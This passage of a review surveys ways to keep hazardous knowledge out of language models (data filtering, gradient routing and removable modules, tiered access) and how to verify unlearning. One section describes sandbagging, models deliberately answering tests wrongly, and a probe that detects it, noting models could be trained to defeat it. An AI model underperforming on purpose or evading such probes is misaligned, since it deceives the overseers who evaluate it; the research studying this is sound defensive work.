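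In other tests, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences or the humanities. The models also answered ordinary health questions in their own words, and another language model rated the token-filtered model's answers about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering harmed these answers less, although it lowered some exam scores almost as much.

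### Larger models

The slowdown grew with model size, whether tokens or documents were filtered. As models get larger, filtered ones improve at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones.

This is encouraging for developers of large models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful it finds with a search tool. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

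O'Brien and colleagues' models are larger than Rathi and Radford's, but still not strong. The researchers stopped adding training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 72% on the same questions. A filter that works on a model with limited knowledge of biology may be less effective on one that can work out the missing facts from the remaining data.

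### When the labels are wrong

Nobody has a large collection of text in which experts have marked every medical word, so Rathi and Radford made the labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the labels to neighbouring words to cover whole phrases. Running the sparse autoencoder on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict these labels.

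The token filter worked better, although its finished classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 on tokens and a similar classifier for documents reached 0.94. A document classifier can classify almost every document correctly and still discard many harmless sentences and keep some medical ones.

Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels to test how much labelling errors matter. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further errors mattered less and less. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, which removes more of the category but also more harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. But this takes more computation, and in their experiments aggressive filters made models worse at everything.

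Rathi and Radford found that a classifier trained on rough labels, with every word given the label of its whole sentence or document, was only slightly worse at picking out medical words than one trained on detailed labels. A larger token classifier could also outperform the weaker one that had supplied its labels, but document classifiers did not outperform the classifiers that had labeled their data. Dangerous subjects may be harder, since people agree more readily on what counts as medical than on what counts as hazardous.

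### Can a model refuse what it has not learned?

A model with no knowledge of a subject might not recognise questions about it, so it might answer them with nonsense instead of refusing. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

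Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained with token removal only has to notice unfamiliar words to recognise the missing subject. Recognising toxic text is harder, because the words are familiar and only their use is objectionable. This would explain why their result differs from those of Maini, Li and their colleagues. It also implies that filtered models should have trouble telling parts of the missing subject apart. When tested, they were worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer therefore could not easily train a filtered model to refuse one part of the missing subject and discuss another.

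*Mark, Don't Erase* argues the opposite, that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the dangerous material well. Its method puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining, then trains the model to give hazardous answers when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. Users never receive the marker. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9%, with refusals counted as wrong answers. The average on harmless MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Across 24 training runs, models that knew more of the hazardous material tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.54.

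These results may be compatible because the tasks differed in difficulty. Rathi and Radford asked their models to separate health questions from everyday requests, two very different categories. *Mark, Don't Erase* covers the harder task of separating hazardous biology from ordinary virology, and even its model refused 30% of virology questions when it had to answer in its own words. Knowledge of the subject may help a model make a fine distinction like this but be unnecessary for a broad one. However, a marked model still contains all the dangerous material it learned, so the method suits only closed models, as its developers acknowledge.

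### The cost of deciding early

A developer who filters has to define the category before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. If tests later show that the filter missed something important, the developer has to make the model unlearn it or train again. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and one run took about five days on 128 chips, so they could afford to try several filters. The developer of a leading model can't afford that and would have to choose a filter based on experiments with much smaller models.

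Filtering too much is easier to correct than filtering too little. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train a filtered model on the missing text, for much less than it would cost to start again, and offer the fuller version only to vetted users. It is therefore sensible to filter a little too much when in doubt. Gradient routing is meant to let developers wait until after training to decide whether to remove the category.

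Filtering can also serve purposes other than safety, such as censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, points out that keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events from a model, and that filters based on language models can remove whole viewpoints. If someone filters a public collection of text, every model trained on it will lack the same material, perhaps without its developer knowing. Publishing what a filter removes would help outsiders detect this. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

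Some developers have not yet filtered training data for specific harms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training text, and leaves detection of specific harms to future versions.

For a developer about to train an open-weight model, the evidence favours filtering over unlearning alone, because filtering has a small measured effect on general ability and lasts longer than the post-training methods in these comparisons. The case is weaker for a closed model that can search the web, since the open-book test shows that a filtered model can still do a lot with a text it finds.

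## Can a model be built so that a category can be taken out later?

With gradient routing, a developer trains on all the text and can later delete the parameters reserved for the dangerous part, whereas filtering leaves that part out from the start.

### How gradient routing works

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call their three-step method Expand, Route and Ablate. The developer first adds extra units to some of the model's layers. The model then trains from scratch on all the data, while labels control which parameters each piece of text can change. Finally, the developer deletes the extra units and trains the model briefly on harmless text to repair any damage.

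The second step needs only a small change to ordinary training. In its simplest form, each parameter $\theta_j$ moves after a text $x$ according to

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on the text, the fraction (the gradient) is how much the loss changes when $\theta_j$ changes, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The new part is the mask, $m_j(x)$, which is 1 everywhere for ordinary text, so training proceeds as usual. For text labelled as in the category, it is 1 for the reserved parameters and 0 for the others. All the parameters still help to predict the text, so a model training on a labelled article about chess can use the English it has learned elsewhere, but it stores what is new about chess in the reserved parameters.

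Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The category they wanted to remove was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When they labelled all of these stories, filtering them out removed the category most durably. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it got.

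They then trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 common words connected with virology. At first, deleting the reserved units hurt the model's predictions of general web text more than its predictions of biology papers. After a short repair and an attempt to restore the lost knowledge, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.032 above it on general text. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation lowered the biology figure only to 0.171, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But a rise of 0.182 means the model gave the correct token only about 17% less probability, which is a modest effect for a safeguard.

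### Why unlabelled text can end up in the reserved parameters

Routing a few words can affect a whole subject. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number among a model's activations. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

They call this effect absorption. Suppose a developer labels only half of the chess articles in a collection. The reserved units learn about openings from the labelled half. When the model trains on an unlabelled chess article, those units are still switched on and already predict much of it correctly. The remaining loss is small, so there is little pressure on the other parameters to learn about openings. With filtering, the model learns from an article that the filter misses just as it learns from any other.

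Absorption depends on the reserved units contributing to predictions about unlabelled text. An older design, DEMix, gives each subject its own module and runs only one module at a time. When Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix with some labels missing, the unlabelled stories trained the general module, so deleting the category's module did not remove the knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the category. They turned off the masks and measured how strongly each new story would change each group of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. Spanish stories would have changed mainly the reserved parameters, as the explanation predicts. The evidence from the other parameters was weaker, because Spanish stories would have changed them nearly as much as English ones. The researchers suspect that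 the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The original masks blocked the training signal on its way back through the network, which also altered what other parameters learned. SGTM calculates all the changes normally and then cancels the unwanted ones, as in the formula above. It divides text into three groups:

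| Text | Parameters that help predict it | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as in the category | All | Reserved ones only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently outside the category | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

The last row gives the model practice at working without the reserved parameters, so that it can cope when they are gone.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, where a good deal of biology is likely to be. They trained each model with the same amount of computation and then worked out how much less an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

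| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

An ordinary model would thus need only 1% of the computation to match the SGTM model in biology. High figures are good in the biology column and bad in the others. The negative figures mean the filtered models did better than the ordinary one, because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects.

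Shilov and colleagues prefer SGTM because, at any given loss on the other subjects, its model was worse at biology than either filtered model. This is partly because the strict filter discards the medical articles and the weak filter lets the model learn biology from them, whereas SGTM kept much of the medicine and learned less of the biology. But a developer with a fixed budget might choose the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology as SGTM and did much less harm to performance in medicine and chemistry, where collateral loss matters most.

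The small gap in the biology column could matter more in a larger model, but the model tested was too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. Biology was also a larger share of its training data than dangerous text would probably be in practice.

A second test replaced biology with Wikipedia's "Military and Warfare" category and treated history, biography and transport as the neighbouring subjects. As with biology, SGTM left less military knowledge than either filter at any given loss on other subjects, but its model finished training with a higher loss on those subjects. Further training can restore the knowledge SGTM removes, but this takes about as long as it does for a filtered model and several times longer than after the unlearning method RMU.

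### How much gets past missing labels

The bilingual stories allowed a more exact test of labelling mistakes, because Shilov and colleagues knew which stories were in Spanish and could hide as many labels as they liked. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They define leakage as the ratio of the two:

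$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, SGTM's leakage stayed at or below 0.02 even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Smaller models leaked more. If this trend continues, missing labels will do less harm as models grow, but even the largest model tested is very small, so this prediction is uncertain.

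The researchers also varied how often English text was wrongly labelled as Spanish. Across most combinations of labelling mistakes, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering but left the model somewhat worse at English. Filtering matched SGTM's removal only when it caught every Spanish story.

Spanish is an unusually easy category because nearly every sentence is recognizably Spanish. Hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, so the reserved parameters might respond to it less selectively. The researchers also hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss documents unlike its training examples, such as a lecture transcript in everyday language. Absorption may be weakest for those documents. In a blog post about their method, Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as a question for future research.

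### A separate module for each subject

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once in July 2026. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small modules to each layer of the model, beside a much larger core. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of activations entering this part of a layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

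$E_1$ is the core and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each switch $m_i$ is 1 for on or 0 for off, and $m_1$ is always 1. The layer adds up the outputs of the active parts. In the main experiment, $N$ was 5, with a core and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Setting the virology switch to 0 removes one term from the sum and leaves the core and the other modules unchanged.

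Lisp is harmless, but it stood in for specialised code, such as a company's private software, because it is rare compared with the languages in the general data. The model had 800 million parameters in its ordinary form, and each module added about 49 million. It trained on about 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens for each special subject. The general and specialised papers went through the same formatting, so that a difference in scores would reflect the subject and not the layout.

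When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module predict it together. The module always learns from the paper, and in this experiment the core learned from it half the time. Letting the core learn from such papers more often makes the full model better at the subject but removal less complete. In tests on children's stories, when the core never learned from the special topics, the model with a topic's module switched on matched an ordinary model 88% of the way through training. With the module off, the figure was 69%. When the core always learned from those topics, the figures rose to 104% with the module on and 89% with it off. During a fifth of the training on general text, a randomly chosen module was active, so the core learned to work with or without the modules.

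In the 800-million-parameter model, GRAM performed about as well as filtering on general text and on subjects whose modules were on, and it removed subjects whose modules were off about as thoroughly. With the virology module on, the model predicted virology papers as well as an ordinary model that had completed 98% of its training. It also resisted attempts to restore a deleted subject about as well as a filtered model did.

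A simpler approach did equally well in these tests. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the general data alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each special subject. This keeps the special subjects out of the main model without routing. However, using four adapters together made the model worse at everything, while GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules on. The researchers don't yet know why. They also note that their small amount of specialised data favoured the adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn a subject from much more text.

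### Missing labels, larger models and the fivefold saving

Like filtering, the adapters work less well when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM let the core and every module learn from it. With the special subjects removed, the GRAM model predicted text about them as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering and the adapters. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 96% against 99%.

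This is clearly better than a filter with poor labels. Still, 60% is far above zero, though general English and scientific writing probably account for much of it.

The researchers also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. As the models grew, those without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. The likely reason is that a small model improves at virology mostly by learning general language, which removal doesn't affect, while more of a large model's improvement comes from learning virology itself. However, Roland and colleagues point out in their blog post that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The figures for the two largest sizes come from a single run each, and a change in the training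 procedure at 5 billion parameters pushed GRAM's score on the retained subject above the trend.

If one training run takes an amount of compute $C$, filtering takes $N \times C$ for $N$ versions, while GRAM takes about $C$ for all of them. The fivefold saving that Roland and colleagues report is for five versions, one with only general knowledge and four with one special subject each. To keep the comparison fair, they shortened GRAM's training slightly to make up for the extra units. Since the modules combine well, the same run also provides every other mixture of the four subjects, or $2^4 = 16$ versions in total. A developer who wants only one restricted version saves nothing with GRAM and could filter instead.

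### Millions of removable sources

Ghosal and colleagues took the approach much further with "natively unlearnable" models, or NULLs. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia so that they could later remove any one of about 6 million articles. Each layer has 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks, because a separate module for each article would have made the model impossibly large. When the model trains on an article, the article's title determines which 100 sinks are active. There are vastly more possible combinations of 100 sinks than there are articles, so articles can share some sinks and still have their own combinations.

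Nobody has to mark which facts belong to which article. Training on every article changes the shared units, which keeps disturbing any fact found in only one article. That article's own sinks face much less interference, so they learn the fact first, and training then stores little of it in the shared units. Facts that many articles repeat accumulate in the shared units. When Ghosal and colleagues turned off an article's sinks, the model lost the facts unique to that article and kept those that appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged related facts as fast as they removed the target facts.

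Keeping repeated facts is a drawback for a dangerous category, because the shared units may retain them even after a developer removes every article about the hazard. The method suits a category better when the developer treats the whole category as one source from the start. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter books, alongside 5,000 clusters of web text on related topics. With the books' sinks turned off, the model predicted the novels no better than a model that had never trained on them. Given the opening words of the first book, it continued with a passage about a city council.

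### One model for the public and for vetted users

Companies already give some users stronger models than they give others. According to Roland and colleagues, this is crude because a user gets either everything a model can do or a model that is weaker at everything. With removable modules, the public version and the version for vetted laboratories would differ only in the sensitive subjects. Access could also be partial. When the researchers gradually raised a module's output from 0 to 1, the model gradually regained its ability in that module's subject, and its general performance did not change.

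*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) discusses how to give people who defend computer systems an advantage over attackers. It proposes research on similar arrangements for cybersecurity, including finer tiers of access for trusted researchers and versions of general models restricted to defensive work.

Modules might also help enforce rules about who can use certain knowledge. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes a model that switches on its virology module whenever a question requires it. A separate program detects this, checks whether the user has permission, and blocks the answer if not. An attacker who kept the module from switching on would avoid detection but would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody has tested the idea.

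The arrangement is useful only if the full version performs well, which is hard to achieve. Before the deletion step, an ordinary model could match the biology performance of the SGTM model trained on Wikipedia with 15% of the computation. The strict separation that made removal work had also kept the model from learning the subject well. When Shilov and colleagues relaxed the separation, an ordinary model needed 70% of the computation to match the full version, but removal was less complete than with filtering. GRAM achieved a better balance, and with its virology module the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one.

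The developer also has to guard the full GRAM model. A thief who copied it would get a ready-to-use virology module, which a filtered model would not contain. A mistake in the software that controls the switches could also expose the module. For an open-weight release, the developer can delete the modules first but would still have to protect the original model.

Someone must also decide who counts as a trusted user. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* suggests checking users' identities, which existing services do for less than $2 a person, and requiring official biosafety certificates for the most sensitive material. It estimates that even a badly designed system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But linking people's names to their questions risks surveillance and leaks, and researchers in countries without the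 right certificates could lose access. Vetting also can't stop an approved user from passing answers on.

The developer must choose the categories before training, just as with filtering. If a model has a virology module but none for toxicology, the developer can't easily remove toxicology. NULLs allow a much finer division, but Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem. Developers can still wait until after training to decide whether to remove a category, and for whom. This is useful if tests of the finished model show that a subject is less dangerous than they feared.

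A reader on the forum LessWrong asked Roland and colleagues whether GRAM would remain useful once models could keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply mentioned that this would take extra computation, since a model might first have to read millions of tokens about virology.

No developer is known to use the method in a commercial model. Nobody has yet shown how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions without weakening the separation between its modules. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

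## How can anyone tell whether the knowledge is gone, and is that enough?

Whether developers filter the training data, apply unlearning or delete a module, their usual evidence of success is that the model now gets questions about the category wrong. But a model can get a question wrong because it never learned the answer, because it encodes the answer but outputs something else, or because the treatment damaged it so badly that it can't answer anything on the subject.

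### Lacking knowledge and not showing it

Suppose three models take a test of 1,000 chess questions, each with four options. One has never seen chess and guesses. Another always replies "A". The third knows every answer, but its developer has trained it to give the right one only a quarter of the time. All three score about 25%, so a model that scores at chance may know none of the answers or all of them. If a model picks an option every time and scores far below 25%, it almost certainly knows the subject, because it has to recognise the right answers to avoid them.

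Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". To detect it, Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic method in which an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The model reads a question $q$ with its options, and a program records the activations $x_{q,j}$ at the end of each option $j$. It uses $\mathcal{K}$, a set of questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to do otherwise, to calculate

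$$w = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{K}}\left(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j}\right)$$

where $c$ is the correct option and $k$ is the number of options. The vector $w$ is the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. On a new question, the program picks the option whose activations point furthest in that direction.

Dingeto told eight open-weight models to give wrong answers. A program still identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models did not know. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the program's accuracy fell to the level for unknown questions. It stayed high for a model treated with circuit breaking, so that method seems to leave the knowledge in place and only block its use.

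A low reading is weaker evidence than a high one. RMU works by scrambling activations, which are what the program reads, so the fall may partly reflect the scrambling. Dingeto also warns that a developer could train a model to defeat the test. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) is more pessimistic about unlearning in general. It divides a model into a backbone, which builds the internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing the decoder can remove almost all the information about a secret from the output, but the amount left in the representations depends only on the backbone. This argument applies most clearly to methods that leave the backbone alone. For methods that change it, experiments have to measure how much information survives, and Dingeto's test looks in only one direction among thousands.

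### Answering by elimination

Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that a model can often reject wrong answers without knowing the right one. Suppose a question asks when a certain Soviet chess championship took place and offers 1066, 1812, 1966 and 2066. Anyone who knows roughly when the Soviet Union existed will get it right. A model that rules out one wrong option in every question and guesses among the rest will score 33%, and one that rules out two will score 50%. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored 34–35% on multiple-choice biology, which they could have achieved by eliminating about one option per question.

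A fill-in test, or cloze test, such as the version with hidden options in *Deep Ignorance*, makes elimination harder. The usual multiple-choice score depends on which letter the model rates most likely after reading the question and options together, $p$. The cloze score depends on which answer text it rates most likely after reading the question alone, $q$:

$$\text{letter: } \arg\max_{\ell}\, \Pr(\ell \mid p) \qquad\qquad \text{text: } \arg\max_{a}\, \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q)$$

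Dividing by the length of the answer, $|a|$, keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they contain fewer words. O'Brien and colleagues had to leave out questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. This left 1,076 of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP.

The cloze test still compares four fixed answers, and a model may give one a higher score because it sounds more natural. The test can also miss knowledge that the model would express in other words. Asking the model to write its own answer is closest to how people use it, but then someone has to grade the answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviewed twelve unlearning methods and concluded that multiple-choice scores often overstate success because they don't measure what models write.

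### Tests that mislead in both directions

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the tests critics use to check for knowledge after unlearning can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is. Critics often argue that unlearning is shallow because these tests still detect the knowledge.

A test makes unlearning look less effective than it is if the model learns from the test itself. Feng and colleagues showed this with a model released before anyone had invented the fictional authors in the TOFU test, so its training data could not have included them. After training on questions about some of the authors, the model did better on questions about others. The authors were unrelated, so the model must have picked up patterns in the questions themselves. Had this happened with an unlearned model, an examiner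 might have concluded that the information about the authors had never been removed. A prompt can also give answers away. The right choice among four options is only two bits of information, so a long prompt could in principle contain the answers to hundreds of questions.

The result also depends on the form of the answer. Feng and colleagues compared an untreated model with copies treated with RMU and NPO, and measured how easily a prompt could bring out the right answers to WMDP questions. When the models only had to rate the right letter above the other three, both treatments reduced success slightly. When the right letter had to be the most likely of all possible next tokens, both seemed to work very well. When the models had to write out the answer, RMU still reduced success, but the NPO model tended to do better than the untreated one.

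Feng and colleagues recommend that examiners add as little information as possible, state how much they added, and report results for every format in which people might use the model. They also suggest testing whether a model has memorised particular passages. If it has, unlearning has failed, though a negative result doesn't settle the question. They tried only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks, so their results show that the tests can mislead but not how often. Their criticism doesn't show that unlearning works, because a flaw in a test that found knowledge is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

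### What better evidence would look like

The most informative comparison is with a reference model that never had the knowledge. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which tests whether forgetting in one language carries over to others, uses a score of 0 for a model that matches the reference model and 1 for a model that matches the one before unlearning. In its simplest form, such a score is

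$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where $p_{FT}$, $p_U$ and $p_O$ are the test results of the model before unlearning, the unlearned model and the reference model. If a model scored 80% on chess questions before unlearning and 44% afterwards, and the reference model scores 35%, then $R = 9/45 = 0.2$. A negative $R$ means that the treated model does worse than one that never studied chess, which suggests damage. To keep gibberish from passing for forgetting, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* compares methods only after each has forgotten the same amount in the original language.

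Large models seldom have a reference model, so researchers rely on substitute measures. These measures vary so much that results are hard to compare, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to this practice in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. They want to reserve "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data. Some studies have used TOFU without its reference model. WMDP has no reference model, so Yoon and colleagues say it measures the suppression of a capability. They would call RMU "obfuscation" because it makes a model unreliable on the subject.

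They support this with an example about mathematics. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked solutions without permission and then has to remove their influence. If the examiner asks only the same questions, a model that withholds those answers will pass. But the solutions may have taught the model a general way of reasoning, which it still uses on other problems. Only a comparison with a retrained model would show how much of that skill came from the disputed data.

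Their definition suits legal deletion better than it suits a safeguard. But whatever word a developer uses, it is reasonable to expect them to state what the treated model should match and test whether it does.

When a reference model is unavailable, examiners can combine weaker kinds of evidence. The model should lack the removed knowledge in every question format, including questions it answers in its own words. It should keep harmless knowledge close to the removed category, and tests like those of Ling and colleagues can reveal damage there that a general score misses. Its ignorance should also last through ordinary later training, since developers often update their models. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, further training on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

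Barez and colleagues point out that most tests are run immediately after unlearning and reveal little about how a model will behave after long use. They argue that common methods tend to mask a capability while leaving the underlying patterns largely intact. They would therefore also check whether a model can rebuild the capability from related knowledge. Repeated unlearning makes this harder, because each round starts from a model that the previous round has weakened.

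Barez and colleagues propose that researchers develop other ways to control capabilities. Their January 2025 review predates *Deep Ignorance* and the newer unlearning methods. Verification remains a problem, however, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's unsolved challenges.

### What a developer can honestly claim

Knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove has often proved recoverable, so a developer who has used unlearning should not say that the knowledge has been erased. The developer can report which tests they ran, in which formats, and how the model's scores compared with those of a model without the knowledge. Other people can change an open-weight model after its release, so even an accurate report describes only the version the developer released.

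*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, separates those meant to remove knowledge from those meant to suppress it. It describes suppression as the more practical aim, since thorough removal often means changing all of a model's parameters. That is a good reason to choose suppression, but it doesn't justify calling it removal. A developer who filters the training data can make a stronger claim about where the model's knowledge came from, as long as it also discloses how much the filter probably missed. Barez and colleagues note a similar mismatch in privacy law, which treats data as either deleted or not, while existing tests can give only a probability.

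### Would real ignorance be enough?

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even if a developer removed all of a model's knowledge of the category, people could still use the model for the forbidden purpose, because a language model can learn from its prompt.

Their example is a model that understands a few basic features and builds concepts from them. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and write it as

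$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

With the right prompt, a model can behave much like the original even after the forbidden material has been removed. The same argument applies to a model that never saw the material, so better unlearning can't solve the problem. Removing the features too would make the model worse at other subjects that rely on them, such as zebras.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter what users ask and what models answer, though they expect such filters to be imperfect. A filter also has to recognise the forbidden subject. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A company can remove the character from its image generator, but a program that blocks pictures of him must have learned what he looks like. The complete product would still contain some of the knowledge, in a part that users can't question directly.

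*UnUnlearning* argues from examples and reports no experiments. Its argument is most convincing for concepts that a user can define briefly, like a tiger. It is less convincing for a skill that takes hundreds of details to explain, because the user must already have those details and know which ones matter. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* does support the general point.

A capable model might also work out missing facts by itself, as Barez and colleagues warn. How much it can work out depends on the kind of fact. A model that knows the rules of chess but has read nothing about openings could work out that it is risky to bring the queen out early, but not the moves of a particular game. In science, too, general principles are easier to reconstruct than the result of an experiment that could have gone either way. The published filtering experiments used small models, so they are poor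 evidence of what a leading model of 2026 would fail to infer.

### When the model can search

Shumailov and colleagues define a model's knowledge as all the information available to it, whether in its parameters, in the prompt or in sources it can retrieve. Category removal changes only what is in the parameters. This limitation mattered less when a chatbot could answer only from what it had learned in training. As of 2026, many models work as agents that search the web, read what they find and search again, so the user no longer has to supply the missing text or even know that it exists.

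Search weakens the case for removal most when the missing facts are public and easy to find. Removal is more useful when the facts are scattered, when unreliable sources outnumber good ones, or when practical details never appeared online. An agent without background knowledge may also search for the wrong thing or fail to notice that a source is wrong. The open-book test doesn't measure these difficulties because it gives the model the right passage. A better test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and compare how often and how quickly each completes a harmless research task in the missing subject.

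### One layer among several

Supporters of removal can accept most of these objections, because few propose it as the only safeguard. Barez and colleagues call unlearning one part of a broader safety framework. Removal is useful if it increases the time, skill or money that misuse requires, even if a determined expert could still succeed.

How much a second layer adds depends on who gets past the first:

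$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{refusal fails}) \times P(\text{removal fails} \mid \text{refusal fails})$$

Developers cannot simply multiply the success rates they measure for each safeguard separately. As an invented example, suppose refusals fail for 5% of people who try to misuse a model. If removing the data stops 80% of those people, only 1% get useful help. But the people who defeat refusals may be unusually skilled, and so better able to find the missing text and paste it in. If removal stops only 20% of them, 4% get useful help.

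Strong evidence of ignorance could also help a developer judge a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that durable ignorance could support a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable) based on what a model cannot do. Such a case would be more reassuring than evidence that the model usually refuses, provided it also covers what the model can look up.

### From a harmless test to real harm

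Even a fully reliable test score would not establish how dangerous a model is. O'Brien and colleagues stress that WMDP measures factual knowledge, not the ability to cause biological harm, which may also require interpreting images and using tools. Someone who wanted to cause harm would also need materials, practical skill and time, and a lower test score does not show which of these was the main obstacle. If it was practical skill, a model whose WMDP score falls by 30 percentage points may be no less dangerous than before.

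Removing knowledge may also make the test a less accurate measure of the hazard. An ordinary model learns the harmless and hazardous facts from the same kinds of text, so its score on the harmless ones indicates how much hazardous knowledge it has. Unlearning that targets the harmless facts may lower the score more than it reduces the hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B's scores on WMDP's private questions showed no sign of this, but that is only one model.

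Bogen and colleagues compare the gap between outputs and harm to the use of risk scores in criminal courts. A program may estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but a magistrate decides whether to grant bail, and the same score can lead to different decisions. Similarly, a model's answer does harm only through what somebody does with it. Controlled studies of people carrying out harmless laboratory tasks, with and without a model's help, come closer to measuring its practical effect than any written test. Marshall and colleagues summarise one such randomised trial. Repeating it with a filtered and an unfiltered version of the same model would measure how much removal reduces the model's practical help.
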